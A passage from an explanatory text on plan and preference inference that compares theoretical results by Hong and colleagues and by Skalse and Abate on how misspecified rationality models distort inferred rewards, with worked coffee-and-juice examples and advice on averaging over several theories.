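With complete observations, the program's success hardly depends on which plan the actor chose, but with few observations, its success on one plan poorly predicts its success on the others.

Abdelwahed and colleagues take the decline in accuracy as evidence of planner bias, but some decline would occur even without bias. A program with an independent 80% chance of recognising each plan would recognise all five only 33% of the time. The team also hid a random selection of actions from each plan, so their program may have failed on some plans because it missed the revealing steps. The comparison with the older tests is also unclear. With 10% of the actions visible, the program's accuracy was 85% on the old problems and between 95% and 76% on the new ones, depending on how many of the five plans it had to get right.

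The experiment covers one recogniser, and all five plans come from a program designed to find the most efficient plans for a goal. The new problems therefore test whether a recogniser can handle several sensible routes. They don't include actors who forget a step or turn back halfway.

### When a small error in the model stays small

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour have studied wrong rationality theories more thoroughly than plan recognition researchers have. The central question is whether a nearly right theory gives a nearly right answer. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can fail to, and then find conditions under which a nearly right theory does give a nearly right answer.

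In their setting, a few numbers θ describe the actor's preferences, and the observer picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under her model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actor's real choice probabilities $p$ and the model's probabilities $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

This is zero when the two agree, and grows as the model gives less probability to things the actor really does.

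Their negative result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a dial. An observer can infer an actor's preferences with a squared error more than half the largest possible, even when the actor's behaviour diverges very little from her model. Such an actor exists for any divergence, however small, and any set of observed actions. The proof constructs one by taking the observer's model and adding a narrow spike of probability around each action she has seen, but only for an actor with the preferences she will fail to infer.

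For example, suppose people with low θ like low settings on a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and people with high θ like high settings. One person with low θ is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to stop in an interval at the very top of the dial. The interval is only a trillionth of the dial wide, so she stops there about once in a thousand turns, and her behaviour as a whole barely differs from the model's predictions. But an observer who sees only one of those turns will conclude that she likes high settings.

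Hong and colleagues consider this kind of case unlikely, since someone has to design the quirk around the very actions the observer happens to see. For their positive result, they assume that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in θ. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount $c$. An action can't become less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. Under this assumption,

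$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $\theta^*$ is the truth, $\tilde\theta$ is what the observer infers, and $D$ is the divergence averaged over the situations the actor gets into.

Suppose Alice values coffee 1 unit more than juice. Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 predicts that she will choose coffee 73% of the time, but she chooses it 80% of the time because the mugs are closer than the glasses. An observer who doesn't know about the mugs will infer a preference of 1.39 units, which gives a squared error of 0.15. The divergence is 0.013. If we know that her preference is no stronger than 2 units either way, $c$ is about 0.105 and the formula guarantees a squared error of at most 0.24. If her preference could be as strong as 4 units, the bound rises to 1.5, because people with strong preferences nearly always make the same choice, which makes it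 hard to infer how strong the preference is.

The bound on the squared error in θ is proportional to the model's divergence, so the observer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself.

The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid on which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the actor go up could misjudge θ badly.

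They also bound the divergence when the agent has false beliefs about what actions do, and when it is short-sighted. These bounds are very loose. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid experiments, the bound is 750 for an error of 0.01 in the believed probabilities.

Their experiments are more reassuring. On three grids, simulated actors underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards, and the error in the inferred reward stayed small whenever the divergence was small. The researchers then collected landings from ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was, and the estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation.

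This test is favourable because every step moved the model directly towards the right answer and only one number was unknown. Progress may be less steady when a researcher corrects one human bias but leaves another in place.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the observer has unlimited data and ask exactly how the actor may differ from her model without misleading her. She might want to know only which policy is best for the actor, or to rank every policy correctly.

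An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the best policy even if the actor isn't Boltzmann-rational, as long as the actor takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often. But she will get the full ranking right only if the actor is Boltzmann-rational, although she can be wrong about β.

Suppose Alice likes coffee best, then tea, then juice. She chooses coffee 60% of the time, juice 25% and tea 15%, because the tea is on a high shelf. The observer correctly infers that coffee is her favourite, but wrongly concludes that she prefers juice to tea. If Alice were Boltzmann-rational and the observer's only error were assuming a β twice the real one, the observer would infer the right order but preferences half as strong as Alice's.

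Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes the actor always chooses optimally has no margin for error in that assumption, even if she wants only the best policies. For example, if she sees Alice make coffee on most days and juice on a few, she has to conclude that Alice likes them equally.

This analysis treats a slightly wrong ranking and a completely wrong one alike. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong the ranking is. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance between the inferred and true reward functions guarantees that someone who acts on the inferred one will lose little reward under the true one.

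Their exact condition for a harmless error, when the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, is that the actor always behaves as the observer's model predicts for some reward function within the permitted distance of the true one. The actor's mistakes must therefore look like slightly different preferences. Alice's trouble with the high shelf looks like a mild dislike of tea, so it is harmless if the observer can accept an error of that size. An observer can't easily check this condition without already knowing what the actor wants.

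Skalse and Abate find that if the observer's model changes smoothly with the rewards, as Boltzmann rationality does, the error in the inferred rewards can be large however small the error in the predicted behaviour. If Alice likes coffee 0.01 units more than juice, she chooses it 50.25% of the time at β = 1. If she likes it 0.01 units less, she chooses it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Excluding people with weak preferences doesn't solve the problem, because Alice might value having a drink at 100 units and still care very little which one she has.

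Assuming even a slightly wrong discount factor is also dangerous. Suppose an actor can go straight to the end of a task or pass through a midpoint. Take any set of rewards, then add 900 for reaching the midpoint and subtract 1,000 for the step after it. If the actor's discount factor is 0.90, the later loss counts as 900 and the changes cancel out, so its behaviour stays the same. If the factor is 0.91, the loss counts as 910, which makes the midpoint route worse by 10. An observer who assumes 0.90 can't tell the original rewards from the altered ones, although the two sets can make different routes best for an actor whose factor is 0.91.

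Errors about the actor's beliefs cause the same difficulty. For example, a floor may be icy. On ice, an actor who steps right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for any of these movements, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Stepping right on ice is worth 1 on average under both, so an actor who thinks the floor is icy will behave the same way under either. On a dry floor, stepping right always moves the actor straight right, so it should do so under the first reward function and avoid it under the second. An observer who is wrong about whether the actor thinks the floor is icy could infer the opposite of what the actor wants.

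### Why the two analyses reach different conclusions

Hong and colleagues are optimistic about imperfect models and Skalse and Abate are not, but their theorems don't contradict each other.

| | Hong and colleagues, positive result | Skalse and Abate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences the actor might have | A family that the data can tell apart | Almost any reward function |
| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how policies rank |
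| What a guarantee must cover | The average over possible data | Every possible reward function |
| Conclusion | Small model errors cause small errors | Small model errors can cause large errors |

Alice's near-indifference shows how much the choice of measure matters. An observer who infers −0.01 instead of 0.01 makes a squared error of 0.0004, which is trivial by Hong and colleagues' standard, but the distance is 1, the worst possible, by Skalse and Abate's. A robot that acts on the mistake will serve Alice the wrong drink every morning, though this will matter little to her.

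Skalse and Abate object that squared distance is a poor measure in general. Doubling all of an actor's rewards doesn't change what it should do but can produce a large distance, while two opposite sets of small rewards are close together. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume the data single out one reward function, which data rarely do, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. These criticisms are fair, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge the last two as limitations. They warn that an observer who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could be badly wrong without knowing it.

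One strange pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a worst-case guarantee, even if it involves preferences that hardly anyone has, such as gaining 900 units from one step of a task and losing 1,000 from the next. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such preferences could remove some of their negative results. In the 2023 paper, they note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm if the actor gets a reward from only a single transition between situations. An observer who excludes some preferences would have to be confident that the actor's real ones are among those she kept.

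A nearly correct theory of rationality is probably enough when the agent could want only a few clearly different things and each would show in its behaviour. When its preferences could be almost anything, an observer needs other evidence to rule out the strange ones.

### Biases the observer knows about

A theory can also be wrong in a way that no value of β would fix. Chan and colleagues tested this by simulating actors with the biases described earlier and measuring how much probability an observer gave to the actors' true preferences. In the random environments, an actor faced ten situations with two possible actions in each, and had one of 64 possible sets of preferences.

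When the observer knew the agent's bias, the bias often helped her infer its preferences. After 30 steps, every type of bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed preferences better than perfect rationality did. A simulated driver merging between two cars shows why. The driver had one of four possible sets of preferences, so an observer who learned nothing would give the true set a probability of 25%.

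| Steps the driver looks ahead | Typical probability of the true preferences |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged in the same way regardless of their preferences. Those who looked only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed.

Random error can be informative for a similar reason. If Alice never chose the worse drink, an observer couldn't tell how strongly she prefers the better one.

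The observer did much worse when she wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, and in some cases she would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep her prior. The opening example shows the same pattern, with 63% correct guesses against 90%. Using the wrong model hurt her inferences far more than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another.

The observer could avoid most of this harm with an inexact model. In many cases, she did better than by assuming Boltzmann rationality if she assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. She also did better if she knew that the actor was short-sighted but was wrong about how, such as by assuming a fixed horizon when the actor discounted steeply. This fits Hong and colleagues' experiments, where partial improvements to the model helped.

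Chan and colleagues simulated all their actors and gave each one a single, fixed bias. They did this because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check the answer. Real people have several biases at once, and even if an observer models one correctly, the others could still mislead them.

### What an observer can do about it

The simplest precaution is to repeat the calculation under several theories. In the opening example the answers range from 0.10 to 1, so an observer who reported only 0.98 would hide how much of her confidence came from assuming β = 3. When the friend's report points to H, the range is 0.90 to 1, so she can be fairly confident whichever theory is right.

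If she needs a single number, she can put a prior on β. Suppose she gives equal probability to β = 0 (all three routes are equally likely), β = 1 and β = 3. Averaging the likelihoods over these values gives a move to F a probability of 0.14 if the goal is G and 0.72 if it is H. The likelihood ratio is 5.1, and the probability of H becomes 0.36.

This is lower than 0.53, the plain average of the three answers, because the move is also evidence about β. The actor was probably going to G, and a reliable actor going to G would not have gone to F. Seeing the move raises the probability of β = 0 from 33% to 55% and lowers that of β = 3 to 17%. An observer with a prior on β will become less confident in her predictions when an actor walks in circles. Masters and Sardina's adjustment has a similar effect, but she will also take the friend's report into account.

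She can do better still by testing the theories on past trips whose destinations she knows. Suppose the same actor has made 20 trips to G, starting with D 13 times, C five times and F twice. These trips favour β = 1 over random choice by 124 to 1, and over β = 3 by more than 50,000 to 1. Combined with the equal priors, they bring the probability of H in the opening example to 0.50, so she is still unsure about the goal but now has evidence for how unsure to be.

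Such a test needs outside evidence about the destinations, because we can't infer both what an actor wants and how it decides from behaviour alone. It also assumes that the actor chooses in the same way on the new trip, but someone who is careful on the way to work may wander at weekends.

A prior on β covers only differences in how reliably actors find the best plan. If the actor is short-sighted or has missed some of its options, every value of β may be wrong. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that the observer should include different kinds of theory before refining the strength of any one. Tests of recognition programs should also include several kinds of actor, with more than one plan for each goal, because good results on actors who plan as the program assumes don't show that it can handle others.

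### Inferring a plan instead of a reward function

The theorems about rewards don't transfer directly to plans, most clearly in the case of β. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is harmless, but in the opening example a wrong β moves the probability of H from 0.51 to 0.98. Their result applies to an observer who has seen so much behaviour that only the order of the actor's preferences remains to be settled, and β doesn't affect that order. An observer inferring a plan often has one or two actions and some evidence about the actor's mind, and β determines how much weight to give the actions relative to that evidence.

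The negative theorems may also overstate the danger for plans. Hong and colleagues' construction confines a large change to an infinitesimal range of actions, whereas an actor at A has only four roads to choose from. Many of Skalse and Abate's examples depend on reward functions that no recogniser would include in its list of goals. A short list protects the observer from absurd explanations, provided that it includes the true goal.

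An error about preferences may not affect the inferred plan. If Alice likes coffee 3 units more than juice and the robot estimates the difference as 1 unit, it will still predict that she will reach for a mug.

How accurate a theory the observer needs depends on what she wants to predict. After the move to F, the theories disagree completely about whether the actor is going to G or H. But both routes that begin with F and have no useless steps continue to H, so an actor that sticks to one of them will make the same next move whichever goal it has. If the actor might reconsider, the prediction is less certain, because an actor at F who wants G can reach it in three moves by going on through H or turning back through A.
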